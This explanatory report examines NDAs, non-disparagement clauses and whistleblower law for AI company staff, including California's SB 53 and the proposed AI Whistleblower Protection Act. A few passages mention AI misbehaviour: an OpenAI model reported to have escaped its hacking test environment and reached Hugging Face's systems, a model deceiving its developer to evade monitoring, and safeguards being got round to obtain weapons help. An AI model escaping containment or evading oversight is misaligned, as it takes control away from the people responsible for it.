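An employee has less to fear from a clause if the company can't tell who spoke, but she is easier to identify when few people knew the secret. In *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers*, Richter and Kusner (2026) describe an employee who reports a concern confidentially to an outside auditor. If the auditor investigates her company soon afterwards, managers can work out who probably reported it. Richter and Kusner propose adding random noise to the auditor's count of reports, so that the auditor sometimes investigates a company that nobody has recently reported. A setting called delta limits how much a company can learn by watching whom the auditor investigates. With delta at 0.1, the investigations can improve the company's chance of guessing correctly whether a particular report exists by at most five percentage points. This protects only reports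 to the auditor, and wouldn't help someone who wants to criticise the company under her own name.

The example also leaves out conscience. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign OpenAI's papers even though he expected refusing to cost him nearly $2 million, so some people will accept a much worse bet than this one. A warning system that depends on such people will miss everyone else's concerns.

### Evidence that people hold back

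Wynn-Williams's history suggests that a clause can deter someone for years without being enforced. She says the 2017 agreement kept her from speaking publicly and fully about what she had seen at Facebook. In 2024 she made a report to the Securities and Exchange Commission and agreed to publish the book. She attributes the change to public statements by Meta that she took to mean it would no longer enforce such terms against people who disclosed unlawful conduct at work. Her account deserves some caution because it supports her lawsuit, in which she argues that Meta must stand by those statements, but about seven years did pass between the signature and the book deal.

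The order has since affected what she says on other subjects. In an essay quoted in *Meta Has Legally Gagged a Former Employee From Spilling Its Dark Secrets* (Wilkins, 2026), she describes rehearsing sentences and wondering which word will bring the next legal letter. "So many times I go to say something and just... stop," she writes. Political Quarterly argues that such cases also make people censor themselves even when no company has threatened them. That is plausible, but one person's experience can't show how common such self-censorship is.

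The economists Jason Sockin, Aaron Sojourner and Evan Starr found broader evidence by studying laws in California, Illinois and New Jersey that limited employers' use of NDAs to hide unlawful conduct at work, such as harassment. They compared employee reviews on the website Glassdoor in industries where NDAs are common with those in industries where NDAs are rare. After the laws changed, employers in the NDA-heavy industries got worse ratings, and more reviewers mentioned harassment.

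Glassdoor reviews are anonymous and employers very rarely sue over them, so this is good evidence that people obey clauses nobody is enforcing. It can't show how many warnings about AI models go unheard. A bad review describes working conditions that many colleagues share, but a dangerous test result may be known to only a handful of people, whom the company could quickly identify. An AI researcher also has far more at stake. On the other hand, someone who gives up on a review because of a vague worry about a contract might take more trouble over a risk to thousands of lives.

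The 30 famous whistleblowing cases that Beri and Baker studied give some idea of what happens to people who speak out. They collected 58 facts about each case from interviews and news reports. Between 57 and 67 per cent of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation, and between 43 and 57 per cent suffered harm to their career prospects. These figures are ranges because the sources didn't settle every case. Four people received death threats. Fear of retaliation had weighed against reporting in more than 40 per cent of cases. At least 87 per cent of the whistleblowers seem to have acted at least partly for moral reasons.

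Everyone in that sample overcame the fear, so the study can't measure how many others did not. The researchers tried to collect information about colleagues who had stayed silent, but found too little to publish. Famous cases may also involve worse retaliation than ordinary ones, since retaliation helps make a case newsworthy. The published figures don't separate the effect of a contract from that of dismissal or harassment. Richter and Kusner cite several other studies in which people who expected retaliation were less likely to say they would report wrongdoing. Those studies measure intentions, and people may act differently when they have a real secret to disclose and their own finances are at stake.

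The evidence from AI companies is mostly individual testimony, such as the accounts of former OpenAI staff. A confidential survey could ask researchers whether they had ever kept a safety concern to themselves because of something they had signed, though the most worried might not trust the promise of confidentiality. OpenAI released former staff from their non-disparagement clauses in 2024, which allows another test. If the clauses had been holding them back, they should have criticised the company more in public afterwards. The comparison would be imperfect because the scandal that led to the releases also gave them new reasons to criticise OpenAI and made journalists keener to call them.

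## Reports to regulators under general American law

An American company will usually lose if it tries to enforce a confidentiality clause against someone who told a government agency about suspected lawbreaking. Employees are much less protected if they report a danger that breaks no law, or if they copy a large number of files when leaving. Both problems matter at AI companies, because few American laws deal with the safety of AI models and most of the evidence is on the developer's computers.

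### Weighing a promise against the public interest

Judges often start from section 178 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of American contract law. Under it, a promise is unenforceable if legislation makes it so, or if a public policy against enforcing it clearly outweighs the interest in enforcing it. The word "clearly" favours a company trying to enforce a clause. Under California case law, a judge should void a contract only when the case is "free from doubt", as a federal judge in the Southern District of California noted in *Erhart v. BofI* (2017).

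LibreTexts' *Bargains Made Illegal by Common Law* lists what a judge must weigh in deciding whether to enforce a promise that conflicts with public policy. The factors in favour are the parties' expectations, what one of them would lose if the promise were not enforced, and any public interest in enforcing it. Against these, the judge weighs how strong the opposing policy is, whether refusing enforcement would further it, how serious and deliberate any misconduct was, and how closely that misconduct relates to the disputed term.

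Judges look for the opposing policy in statutes, regulations and earlier decisions. The researcher who knows about the nerve-agent test would need to point to a law that encourages reports like hers, rather than rely on a general feeling that the public ought to hear about dangerous AI.

In *Cariveau v. Halferty*, a California case from 2000, a securities agent had recommended unsuitable investments and would return the investor's money only if the investor promised to tell nobody what had happened, including regulators. The investor later wrote to the agent's employer, which led to the agent's dismissal and to sanctions from the industry's regulator. The agent sued for breach of contract and lost. The agent's only argument for the clause was that the law encourages people to settle disputes, and the court thought that demanding such a promise was itself misconduct.

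### A right that employers cannot buy

In 1996 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal laws against discrimination at work, was investigating three complaints of sexual harassment at the drug company Astra USA. At least eleven employees who said they had suffered or witnessed harassment had signed settlements with Astra in which they promised not to file complaints with the EEOC or help anyone else who did. One former employee told an investigator that she had relevant information but that her settlement prevented her from disclosing it. Only 26 of the 90 employees the EEOC contacted replied, though nobody proved that the settlements were the reason.

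In *EEOC v. Astra U.S.A., Inc.* (1996), the First Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that employees' promises not to help the EEOC were void. The court reasoned that an employee's right to talk to the agency exists for the public's benefit and is therefore "not a right that an employer can purchase from an employee". This is a good answer to the argument that anyone paid for her silence should keep her side of the bargain.

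Astra argued that the EEOC could use subpoenas to compel testimony. The judges rejected the idea that employees should speak to the agency only if it approached them first. They also gave no weight to the narrower reading of its agreements that Astra offered after the EEOC challenged them.

The First Circuit did not decide whether a promise not to file a complaint is also void. The court recognized that the EEOC can't begin an investigation until somebody files a complaint, but that employers will be less willing to settle if the employee can file one afterwards. Another federal appeals court had already held such promises void in 1987, according to the National Law Review. The question matters for AI companies because an agency can't ask about a dangerous test result if it has never heard of the test, so someone has to approach the agency first.

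### How many files can a whistleblower take?

Mary Cafasso was chief scientist at General Dynamics C4 Systems, a military technology contractor. She believed the company was concealing inventions that the Army had a right to use. After learning she would lose her job, she copied almost eleven gigabytes of company data. She was preparing a lawsuit under the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue over fraud against the government and keep a share of the money recovered.

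Cafasso chose what to copy by looking at file names. If something seemed relevant, she testified, "I just grabbed the whole folder." She ended up with confidential legal advice, trade secrets belonging to other contractors, and a patent application under a government secrecy order. The company sued her for breaking her confidentiality agreement and won.

In *Cafasso v. General Dynamics C4 Systems* (2011), the Ninth Circuit saw "some merit" in an exception to confidentiality agreements that would let whistleblowers take documents. It did not decide whether to adopt one, because no sensible exception would have covered what Cafasso did. Anyone relying on such an exception would have to show that taking the documents was reasonably necessary to pursue a fraud claim. The court also upheld an order that she pay some of the company's legal fees, although it accepted that such orders may frighten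 other whistleblowers. Her fraud claim failed because she had not identified any false demand for government money.

In early 2015 Charles Matthew Erhart, an internal auditor at BofI Federal Bank in San Diego, reported suspected wrongdoing to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the bank's main regulator. He copied bank files that he said related to his allegations. He also emailed his mother a spreadsheet containing customers' social security numbers, because he feared that the bank would destroy evidence. That October he sued the bank for retaliation. The New York Times reported the lawsuit the next day, the share price of the bank's parent company fell by 30 per cent, and within days the bank sued him for breaking his confidentiality agreement.

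In 2017 the trial judge, Cynthia Bashant, separately considered each thing Erhart had done with the bank's information. She had to assume his version of the disputed facts was true, because a jury had not yet heard the case.

| What Erhart did | Could the bank enforce the clause? |
|---|---|
| Gave information to the two regulators | No |
| Copied bank files | Not if copying them was reasonably necessary to support his allegations |
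| Emailed customer data to his mother | Not if he was protecting relevant evidence that he reasonably feared the bank would destroy |
| Gave confidential information to the press, which he denied | The whistleblower laws he cited would not stop it |
| Put information in his public lawsuit | Not if he reasonably needed to include it to bring his claim |

Bashant gave two practical reasons for letting whistleblowers take some documents. Investigators receive thousands of tips and need evidence to tell the good ones from the bad. A company may also destroy its records, as the accounting firm Arthur Andersen did when it shredded two tons of documents just before the SEC investigated Enron. Other judges have been less sympathetic. In 2007 one refused to let employees "pilfer a wheelbarrow full" of documents merely because the contents might help them report wrongdoing.

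In May 2022 a jury awarded Erhart $1.5 million and rejected all six of the bank's claims against him, according to the press release *Whistleblower Wins Jury Verdict Against BofI Federal Bank* (2022). The bank said it had dismissed him for failing to return from medical leave, but it produced no evidence that it had dismissed anyone else for that reason. The Ninth Circuit upheld the award in February 2025, ten years after he first contacted the SEC (*Erhart v. BofI Federal Bank*, 2025).

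In the meantime, the bank sued Erhart's mother and his former girlfriend, whose computer he had used to read bank documents. Its chief executive, Gregory Garrabrants, sued Erhart in state court because some of the documents he had sent to regulators contained Garrabrants's personal information. The jury awarded Garrabrants $1,502. According to Proskauer's *Garrabrants v. Erhart* (2024), the trial court then ordered Erhart to pay more than $1.3 million towards Garrabrants's legal fees. An appeals court reversed the judgment in 2023 because the trial judge had given the jury the wrong instructions.

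An AI researcher who copies only the report of one dangerous test would be in a far stronger legal position than one who copies a folder that also contains model weights. Either researcher could avoid most of the legal risk by copying nothing and telling the agency exactly which documents to demand, but that only works if the agency acts before the documents disappear.

### What California's general whistleblower law protects

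LawAI's guide, written before California passed its frontier AI law, called section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code the most important whistleblower protection for staff at the leading AI companies.

Under section 1102.5, an employer may not adopt or enforce any rule or policy that prevents an employee from reporting a violation of the law to a government or law enforcement agency. The same protection covers reports to a manager, or to a colleague with the authority to investigate or correct the problem, and testimony to a public body holding an inquiry. It doesn't cover reports to a journalist or an outside safety group. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that her information reveals a violation of a federal, state or local rule, but she is protected even if she turns out to be wrong.

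An employer may not retaliate against an employee for making such a report, because it suspects she is about to make one, or because a relative of hers has made one. The penalty is up to $10,000 per employee for each violation and goes to the employee who suffered the retaliation. A court can also order the employer to pay her legal fees.

The section does not mention contracts, but a judge can cite it as evidence of public policy when deciding not to enforce one, as Bashant did in Erhart's case.

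The largest gap is that something dangerous may be legal. LawAI imagines a company whose internal tests show that a model gives very effective help to someone making a biological weapon, after a little work to get round its safeguards. The company releases the model anyway. If the release is legal, section 1102.5 does not protect an employee who warns the government. The state's official workplace notice, CSUDH's *Whistleblower Protection Act*, lists an exception for unsafe working conditions. That exception covers hazards to employees at work, so it would protect a complaint about a chemical leak in the company's laboratory but not one about a model that helps people outside the company make the same chemical.

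The employee may still be able to find a violation to report. Companies cannot legally deceive their customers, so if this company had advertised that the model could not give such help, she could report the false advertising. But an employee shouldn't have to rely on advertising law to warn the government about a biological weapon. New safety laws, including California's frontier AI law, also make section 1102.5 more useful, because staff can report violations of them.

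Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, point to laws that avoid this problem by protecting reports of danger directly. Federal employees need only reasonably believe that they are revealing a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety" to be protected. Other laws protect railway workers who report hazardous conditions in good faith and private employees in Illinois who report serious public dangers.

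Bullock and Arnold were commenting on a draft that seemed to suggest protecting reports of lawful but risky conduct only where the conduct broke the company's own policies. They objected that this would reward companies for having weak policies. They were right, because if a developer had no policies on such conduct, its staff would have no protection for reporting it.

Section 1102.5 also makes an exception for employers that act against an employee for violating the confidentiality of trade secrets. If a researcher sent an agency the details of an unpublished training method, the company could argue that it dismissed her for disclosing a trade secret, not for reporting a violation. She would be safer describing the violation and leaving out technical details that the agency doesn't need.

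### The SEC's rule against impeding reports

The most specific federal rule on these contracts protects investors. In 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act created a programme under which the SEC pays whistleblowers between 10 and 30 per cent of the money it collects in large cases. To protect the programme, the SEC adopted Rule 21F-17, which bars anyone from acting to "impede" a person from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible violation of securities law. Enforcing a confidentiality agreement to stop such a report, or threatening to enforce one, breaks the rule.

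The rule also applies to privately held companies. In September 2023 the SEC (2023) announced charges against Monolith Resources, a privately held energy and technology company in Nebraska with 236 employees. Wiley's *Think Because You Are a Private Company the SEC Is Not Your Problem? Think Again* quotes a passage from Monolith's separation agreements that let departing staff file a charge with any government agency. But the agreements required them to give up any money they might earn by taking part in an agency's case. Monolith paid $225,000, according to Troutman's *SEC Charges Privately Held Monolith Resources for Violating Whistleblower Protection Rules* (2023).

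The SEC objects to waivers of whistleblower awards because the awards are meant to persuade people to take the risk of reporting. In the Astra case, by contrast, the trial court had held that employees could give up their right to damages as long as they remained free to talk to the EEOC.

Other companies have paid much larger sums. In January 2024, J.P. Morgan's securities business paid $18 million over agreements that let clients answer the SEC's questions but not contact it on their own initiative. A year later, the investment firm Two Sigma paid $90 million, but that settlement also covered its failure to fix known weaknesses in its investment models, according to the National Law Review's *SEC Charges Two Sigma Impeding Whistleblowing Separation Agreements*. The $90 million total is therefore a poor guide to the SEC's penalty for a bad agreement alone.

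The Foot Locker case of May 2026 is a better guide. The SEC's *In re Foot Locker* (2026) found that between July 2020 and June 2024, about 148 departing employees signed separation agreements that broke the rule. Like Monolith's staff, they gave up their right to whistleblower awards. Foot Locker paid $148,000, or $1,000 per agreement according to Debevoise's *SEC Blows the Whistle on Foot Locker* (2026). Troutman (2026) points out that the SEC found a violation even though Foot Locker had removed the wording before the agency contacted it, and that it made no difference whether the company had ever enforced the waiver.

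The Foot Locker case was the first of its kind under Paul Atkins, who became SEC chair in April 2025. Regulatory Oversight's *SEC Foot Locker Order Underscores Continued Focus on Whistleblower Protections* (2026) presents it as a sign of continuity with his predecessor, Gary Gensler. The SEC's legal position has continued, but a single small settlement in Atkins's first 13 months suggests a much slower pace than under Gensler, when the agency settled with seven companies on one day in September 2024. Gibson Dunn's *Securities Enforcement 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) describes the SEC's current approach as "quality over quantity" and notes that its enforcement division had changed directors twice in under a year.

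The SEC still rewards useful information, and in April 2026 it awarded one person more than $50 million (Bloomberg Law, *SEC Awards Whistleblower Over $50 Million for Enforcement Tip*, 2026). A whistleblower can also benefit from Rule 21F-17 when the SEC brings no case. Bashant cited the rule as one reason BofI could not enforce its clause against Erhart's reports to the agency.

### The complaint about OpenAI

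In July 2024 the Washington Post published a letter in which whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate OpenAI's agreements. They alleged that the non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reports to the SEC, and that staff needed the company's permission to disclose confidential information to federal authorities. They also alleged that OpenAI had made staff give up their right to whistleblower awards.

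If the allegations are accurate, the requirement to get permission is probably the clearest violation. An employee who needs OpenAI's permission to report it can't keep her report secret from the company or decide for herself whether to make it. The award waiver resembles the ones that Monolith and Foot Locker paid penalties over. The non-disparagement clause is slightly more open to argument, since OpenAI could say it never meant the clause to cover reports to regulators, even though the wording did.

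OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected the right to make such reports and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms from its exit papers. The Foot Locker order shows that removing a term early does not excuse having used it. A policy that permits reports also does little to help someone whose contract appears to forbid them, because she has to guess which document the company will follow.

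The whistleblowers gave their letter to Senator Charles Grassley, an Iowa Republican who has worked on whistleblower laws for decades. He said OpenAI's practices appeared to have a chilling effect on people's right to speak up. On 1 August he wrote to Sam Altman to ask for the company's current agreements and for evidence that it had changed them. The following May he introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act.

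Outsiders can seldom follow what happens to a complaint like this one, because the SEC does not normally discuss an investigation before it brings a case. The SEC generally has five years from a violation to seek a fine, so for an agreement signed in early 2024 it has until early 2029. At Foot Locker's rate of $1,000 per agreement, the fine for 500 agreements would be $500,000, about a quarter of what Daniel Kokotajlo alone expected to lose by refusing to sign. OpenAI's terms were harsher than Foot Locker's, so the SEC would have grounds to ask for more, but a fine on that scale would have little financial effect on a large AI company.

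The whistleblowers also asked the SEC to make OpenAI tell current and former staff about their right to report. Such a notice might do more good than a fine, because people obey clauses they wrongly think are binding. The trial judge in the Astra case had similarly ordered the company to send his ruling to everyone who had signed a settlement.

### When an AI company sells shares to the public

Before listing on an American stock market, a company files a registration statement with the SEC describing its business and the risks to investors. Rule 21F-17 applies even while the company is private, and lying to its investors already breaks securities law. But the filing gives employees many more statements to compare with what they know.

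Suppose the company states in the filing that before releasing any new model, it tests whether the model could help someone make chemical weapons, and a researcher knows that it skipped the test for its latest model. If a reasonable investor would think this important, the statement may violate securities law. By reporting her safety concern, she would then also be reporting a suspected violation, so both section 1102.5 and Rule 21F-17 can protect her report. If the company admits in the filing that it sometimes skips the test, she may have no violation to report, but the public can at least read the admission.

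The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed in 2002 after the Enron scandal, also protects staff at public companies from retaliation for reporting suspected fraud against shareholders, certain other kinds of fraud, or breaches of SEC rules. They can report to a federal agency, a member of Congress, or a manager. In *Tides v. Boeing* (2011), the Ninth Circuit held that the Act doesn't protect leaks to the media.

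American staff at Google and Meta already have Sarbanes-Oxley's protection against retaliation, because both companies are listed. At a company selling shares to the public for the first time, the protection generally begins when the registration statement takes effect, not when the company files it, so a researcher who complains to her manager in the months between may not be protected. Once the protection applies, an employee can't sign away her rights under it, and an arbitration clause she accepted before the dispute arose can't keep her retaliation claim out of court.

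The Dodd-Frank Act's separate rule against retaliation also covers private companies, but the US Supreme Court decided in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018) that the rule protects only people who have reported to the SEC. Someone at a private AI company who tells only her manager about a fraud on investors has to rely on state law, which in California means section 1102.5.

### Reporting a trade secret

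A report about an AI model can easily contain a trade secret. Since 2016, the Defend Trade Secrets Act has given people immunity from lawsuits and criminal charges under trade secret law if they meet several conditions, which LawAI sets out.

She must make the disclosure in confidence. She can describe a secret training method in a private meeting with an investigator, but not at a public hearing, even if the investigator is in the room. A separate part of the Act lets her include the secret in a court document if she files it under seal, so that the public can't read it.

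The immunity applies only if a person discloses the trade secret to a federal, state or local government official, directly or through an intermediary, or to a lawyer. It doesn't cover disclosures to journalists or outside groups that evaluate AI models. It doesn't appear to cover disclosures to foreign officials either, so a researcher in San Francisco who sent a trade secret to the British government's AI Security Institute could not count on it.

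Her only purpose must be to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. She doesn't have to prove the violation, but the company will look for signs of another motive, such as a new job with a rival or a book contract. This condition also leaves the same main gap as section 1102.5. If a company legally releases a dangerous model, the immunity doesn't cover a warning that contains the company's trade secrets, however serious the danger and however discreetly she delivers the warning.

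The immunity covers claims under trade secret law. If the company instead sues her for breaking her confidentiality agreement, she may still need the public policy argument that Erhart used. The immunity doesn't stop the company from dismissing her, and section 1102.5 may not help because of its exception for trade secrets. The immunity also doesn't excuse breaking into files she had no right to open.

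Employers are supposed to mention the immunity in the confidentiality agreements they give their staff. An employer that leaves it out of an employee's agreement can't recover extra damages or legal fees from that employee in a federal trade secrets case. An AI researcher may therefore find a paragraph about the immunity in her contract.

She may also have to prove in court that she met the conditions. Timothy Loftus, who worked for the insurer Unum, took company documents and gave them to his lawyer. Unum sued him, and he asked a federal judge in Massachusetts to dismiss its trade secrets claim, citing the immunity. The judge refused in 2016 because nobody had yet established what the documents contained or whether Loftus had used them for anything else. An AI researcher who talks to a lawyer before she copies anything avoids most of that dispute, and she can find out whether the danger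 that worries her involves a violation of any law.

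## Laws and bills written for AI company staff

If the lawyer finds no violation, section 1102.5 won't protect the researcher's report, but a newer California law might. Most of Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish safety policies and report serious incidents. A shorter part, sections 1107 to 1107.2 of the state's Labor Code, protects some of their staff when they report dangers, even legal ones. A bill pending in Congress would protect more people and cover much smaller dangers.

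### The contracts SB 53 forbids

SB 53 applies to a "frontier developer", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, an AI model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. The enacted text, *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025), contains two bans on contracts concerning "covered employees", roughly those whose jobs involve handling serious safety risks.

Under the first ban, a frontier developer may not "make, adopt, enforce, or enter into" a rule or contract that prevents a covered employee from making certain reports, and it may not punish the employee for making them. Because the ban covers enforcement, it also protects people who signed agreements before 2026. For example, a company can't now use a broad NDA from 2023 to block one of these reports.

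The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk, which the law defines narrowly, or that the company has broken SB 53's transparency rules. Under those rules, a frontier developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing such risks and follow it. If the company commits in its plan to hold back any model that fails a certain test, but releases one anyway, a covered employee can report that without having to show how many people the model might kill.

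The second ban stops a frontier developer from entering into a contract that prevents a covered employee from making a disclosure protected by section 1102.5, such as reporting fraud to an agency. This ban omits the word "enforce", so it seems to apply only to new contracts. The gap is probably small, since section 1102.5 itself forbids employers to enforce rules or policies against such reports.

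Neither ban mentions non-disparagement clauses, but both can apply to them. A frontier developer that used OpenAI's old wording today would have to exempt a covered employee's reports to the state's attorney general. It could still forbid the employee to criticise its safety policy in a newspaper.

### Where a report can go

A covered employee can report to the California attorney general, to a federal authority, to anyone with authority over her, or to another covered employee who has the power to investigate or correct the problem. She can also use the attorney general's whistleblower hotline.

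The list leaves out the Office of Emergency Services, even though developers must report their safety incidents to that state agency. Members of the public can report incidents to it too. If an employee sends it evidence of a violation, she should be protected by section 1102.5, which covers reports to any government agency. If she sends it a warning about a lawful danger, neither law clearly protects her. She would be safer writing to the attorney general, who can pass her report to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or another state agency. The report is exempt from California's public records law, and the attorney general must consider the risk to trade secrets before passing it on.

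Large developers must also run an internal channel through which covered employees can report anonymously. The company has to update the employee each month on its investigation and share the reports with its officers and directors every quarter, except any whom a report accuses. Luskin (2025), in *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, criticises the law overall but credits it with recognising that staff need a secure channel and need to know their rights. However, anonymity gives an employee little protection when only four people have seen the test result being reported.

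### Who is a covered employee?

SB 53 defines a covered employee as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, a loss of control over a model that kills or injures someone, and certain thefts of model weights. They also include a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring, if it does so outside a test designed to provoke this behavior and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

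The person who tests models for weapons knowledge clearly qualifies. An engineer who maintains the training software and sees the result on an internal message board probably doesn't. She can still report violations of SB 53 under section 1102.5, but if the company has broken no rule, she has no protection for telling the attorney general what she saw. The company also has some influence over who is covered because it writes the job descriptions, although a judge would presumably look at what people actually did.

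The definition doesn't mention former employees, so a company can argue that someone who has left is no longer "responsible" for assessing anything. The former employee's lawyer can reply that the act requires courts to interpret it liberally. In 1997 the US Supreme Court also read "employees" in a federal anti-retaliation rule to include former employees, partly because people often complain about their employer after losing their job. California's courts don't have to interpret a different statute the same way, and none appears to have decided the question.

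Whether the law covers an exit agreement may depend on when it is signed. A tester who signs on her last day is still an employee when the contract is made, so a clause blocking reports to the attorney general would break the law. If she signs three weeks later, as OpenAI's 60-day window used to allow, the company can argue that she was no longer covered. It would be strange for her rights to depend on that, and the legislature could fix it by adding "including a former employee" to the law.

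Contractors are in an even weaker position because the law doesn't mention them. The term "employee" is hard to apply to a freelance tester unless a court finds that the company should have treated the tester as one.

### How high is "catastrophic"?

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Commentary from before the law passed can mislead on this point. Bullock and Arnold, for instance, described a draft that used the term "critical risks".

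The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or escaping the control of its developer or user. The law excludes dangers from information already publicly accessible in much the same form, and a fall in the value of a company's shares doesn't count as property damage.

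This list may exclude more warnings than the numerical thresholds do. It omits the risk that a model helps someone build an ordinary bomb, however many people the bomb could kill. It also omits cyberattacks that a person directs with a model's help, because the law covers only conduct without meaningful human oversight. Bullock and Arnold imagine a model that testers can persuade to plan and carry out attacks on critical infrastructure, causing tens of millions of dollars in damage. That is far below the enacted law's $1 billion threshold, and an attack under close human direction might fall outside the law however much damage it caused.

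Suppose a test suggests a new model could help someone make a nerve agent and kill 20 people. The company has broken no law. The tester who got the result wants to tell the attorney general.

SB 53 doesn't protect the tester if the only danger is 20 deaths. But the law counts serious injuries together with deaths, so an attack that killed 20 people and seriously injured 31 would meet its threshold. Test results also don't normally include a death toll. A test might show that the model correctly answers questions about difficult steps in making the chemical, but the number of victims would depend on how much the attacker made and where he released it. A tester could therefore reasonably believe that a model able to help kill 20 people could help kill 60.

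For chemical and biological weapons, the threshold may therefore be less of a barrier than it looks. The employee would not have this argument if the test had been about ordinary explosives. Even so, she has to work it out before she risks her job, knowing that the company's lawyers will later argue for the smaller number.

### Proving retaliation under SB 53

Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody can prove that a dismissal was retaliation. They mention a safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026 after she objected to a product launch. OpenAI says the reasons were unrelated. SB 53 makes retaliation easier to prove. A covered employee has to show that their report more likely than not contributed to the company's decision. The company must then show, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have done the same thing for legitimate reasons without the report.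 That standard is much harder to meet, and a vague complaint about the employee's performance shouldn't be enough.

SB 53 also lets a covered employee seek a temporary order against her employer before her case is over. Under the codified section, Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1* (2025), a judge can issue the order once there is reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the rule. The judge must consider the chilling effect on other covered employees, and an appeal by the company doesn't suspend the order. A dismissed tester could therefore ask for her job back while the lawsuit continues, whereas Charles Matthew Erhart, the bank auditor, waited ten years for a final answer from the courts. Sarah Wynn-Williams's case also involved an emergency order, but there Meta obtained it.

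The penalties are weaker. A court can make the company pay the legal fees of an employee who wins her case, and she can also pursue remedies under other laws. But SB 53's civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation applies to a large developer's transparency duties, not to the sections about staff. Many of these clauses deter staff from speaking even when the company never enforces them, but the act itself sets no fine for putting a forbidden clause in a contract and leaving it unenforced.

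No lawsuit or report under the whistleblower sections appears to be public yet, but reports are confidential, so employees may have made some. From January 2027 the attorney general must publish an annual summary of the reports from covered employees, with identifying details removed.

### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

U.S. Senator Charles Grassley's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792) has two other Republican sponsors and three Democratic ones. It would protect people who report any of three things: breaches of federal law connected with AI, security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI, and "any failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The bill calls such a failure an "AI violation" but would not make it illegal.

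This test already applies to federal employees. Judges consider how likely, how imminent and how serious the harm is, and Sayidali and colleagues note that courts have not taken the test to require a catastrophe. Bullock and Arnold expect that the bill would not cover fears about highly speculative future harms. They compare the gap the bill would fill to the early history of Napster, a music-sharing service founded in 1999. Courts took years to settle whether such services were legal, and by then similar sites had spread.

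A risk of twenty deaths would surely count as a substantial danger. A test showing which steps the model can explain would make the danger specific, unlike a general worry about future models. The tester wouldn't need to estimate whether more than 50 people might die, and it wouldn't matter whether the weapon was a nerve agent or a bomb.

But she would need to reasonably believe the company had failed to respond properly. If the result came in this morning and her managers have postponed the release to investigate, there is no failure for her to report. If they release the model unchanged, she can tell a regulator, the police, any member of Congress or a manager. The bill doesn't cover a report to a journalist.

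In 2026 an OpenAI model broke out of the environment in which the company was testing its hacking skills and reached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Sayidali and colleagues find it unclear whether current law would have protected an employee who saw the risk beforehand and warned the government. She would have needed to foresee more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage under SB 53, whereas a specific danger to public safety or national security would have been enough under S. 1792.

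The bill explicitly covers former employees and contractors. It also covers how a company treats people after they leave, because it forbids discrimination in the terms of "post-employment" as well as employment. A former employee excluded from a share sale could argue that this wording protects her, though the bill doesn't mention equity.

### What the bill would do to clauses and arbitration

S. 1792 would prevent any contract from waiving or altering the "rights and remedies" it creates. Bullock and Arnold think this clearly resolves the problem of NDAs. It probably does for reports the bill protects, but the wording is less direct than that of California's SB 53. SB 53 bars companies from making or enforcing certain contracts, while S. 1792 would give people a right not to suffer retaliation for a "lawful act" of reporting, which they couldn't sign away. A company could argue that suing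 over a broken promise isn't retaliation, or that handing over trade secrets wasn't lawful. A judge would have good reasons to reject the first argument, since the bill also forbids threats and harassment, direct or indirect. But an employee reading her contract would find California's rule easier to apply. S. 1792 also wouldn't fine companies for keeping a misleading clause in their paperwork.

An employer couldn't use an arbitration clause to keep a whistleblower's retaliation claim out of the Labor Department or the courts. That would be a gain, but the wording doesn't clearly stop a company from starting its own arbitration over a broken agreement, as Meta did against Wynn-Williams.

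A person who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Labor Department. If the department hadn't made a final decision within 180 days, she could sue in federal court and ask for a jury trial. The burden of proof would work much as it does under SB 53. If she won, she would get her job back, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation, including her legal fees.

Based on the Anthropic pay data that Gitau and colleagues cite, twice the lost pay of an engineer who was out of work for a year would be about $1.1 million if the court counted equity as pay, and between about $480,000 and $620,000 if it did not. Someone who had resigned before she spoke would have lost no pay, so she would have to rely on general compensation and on the court's power to order "any other appropriate remedy".

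The bill offers whistleblowers no rewards. Bullock and Arnold report that the SEC had paid whistleblowers more than $2.2 billion since 2012, but that money comes from penalties for lawbreaking. Legal dangers bring in no penalties, so a similar scheme for AI would need another source of money.

### New York and Illinois already use the lower bar

Sayidali and colleagues write that most states protect only reports of lawbreaking, and they name New York as the exception. Section 740 of New York's Labor Law, which is not specific to AI, protects private-sector employees who tell a supervisor or a public body about something they reasonably believe poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. It also covers former employees and many individual contractors.

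The tester with the 20-deaths result would therefore be better off working in her company's New York office than in San Francisco. There, she would normally have to raise the problem with her employer before going to a public body, with exceptions for cases such as imminent and serious danger. Section 740 mainly prohibits retaliation and deals less directly with confidentiality clauses than SB 53 does.

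New York's newer RAISE Act requires AI developers to publish safety policies and report incidents, much as SB 53 does. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the act gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, while California usually gives them 15 days. The act helps staff mainly by creating more rules whose violation they can report.

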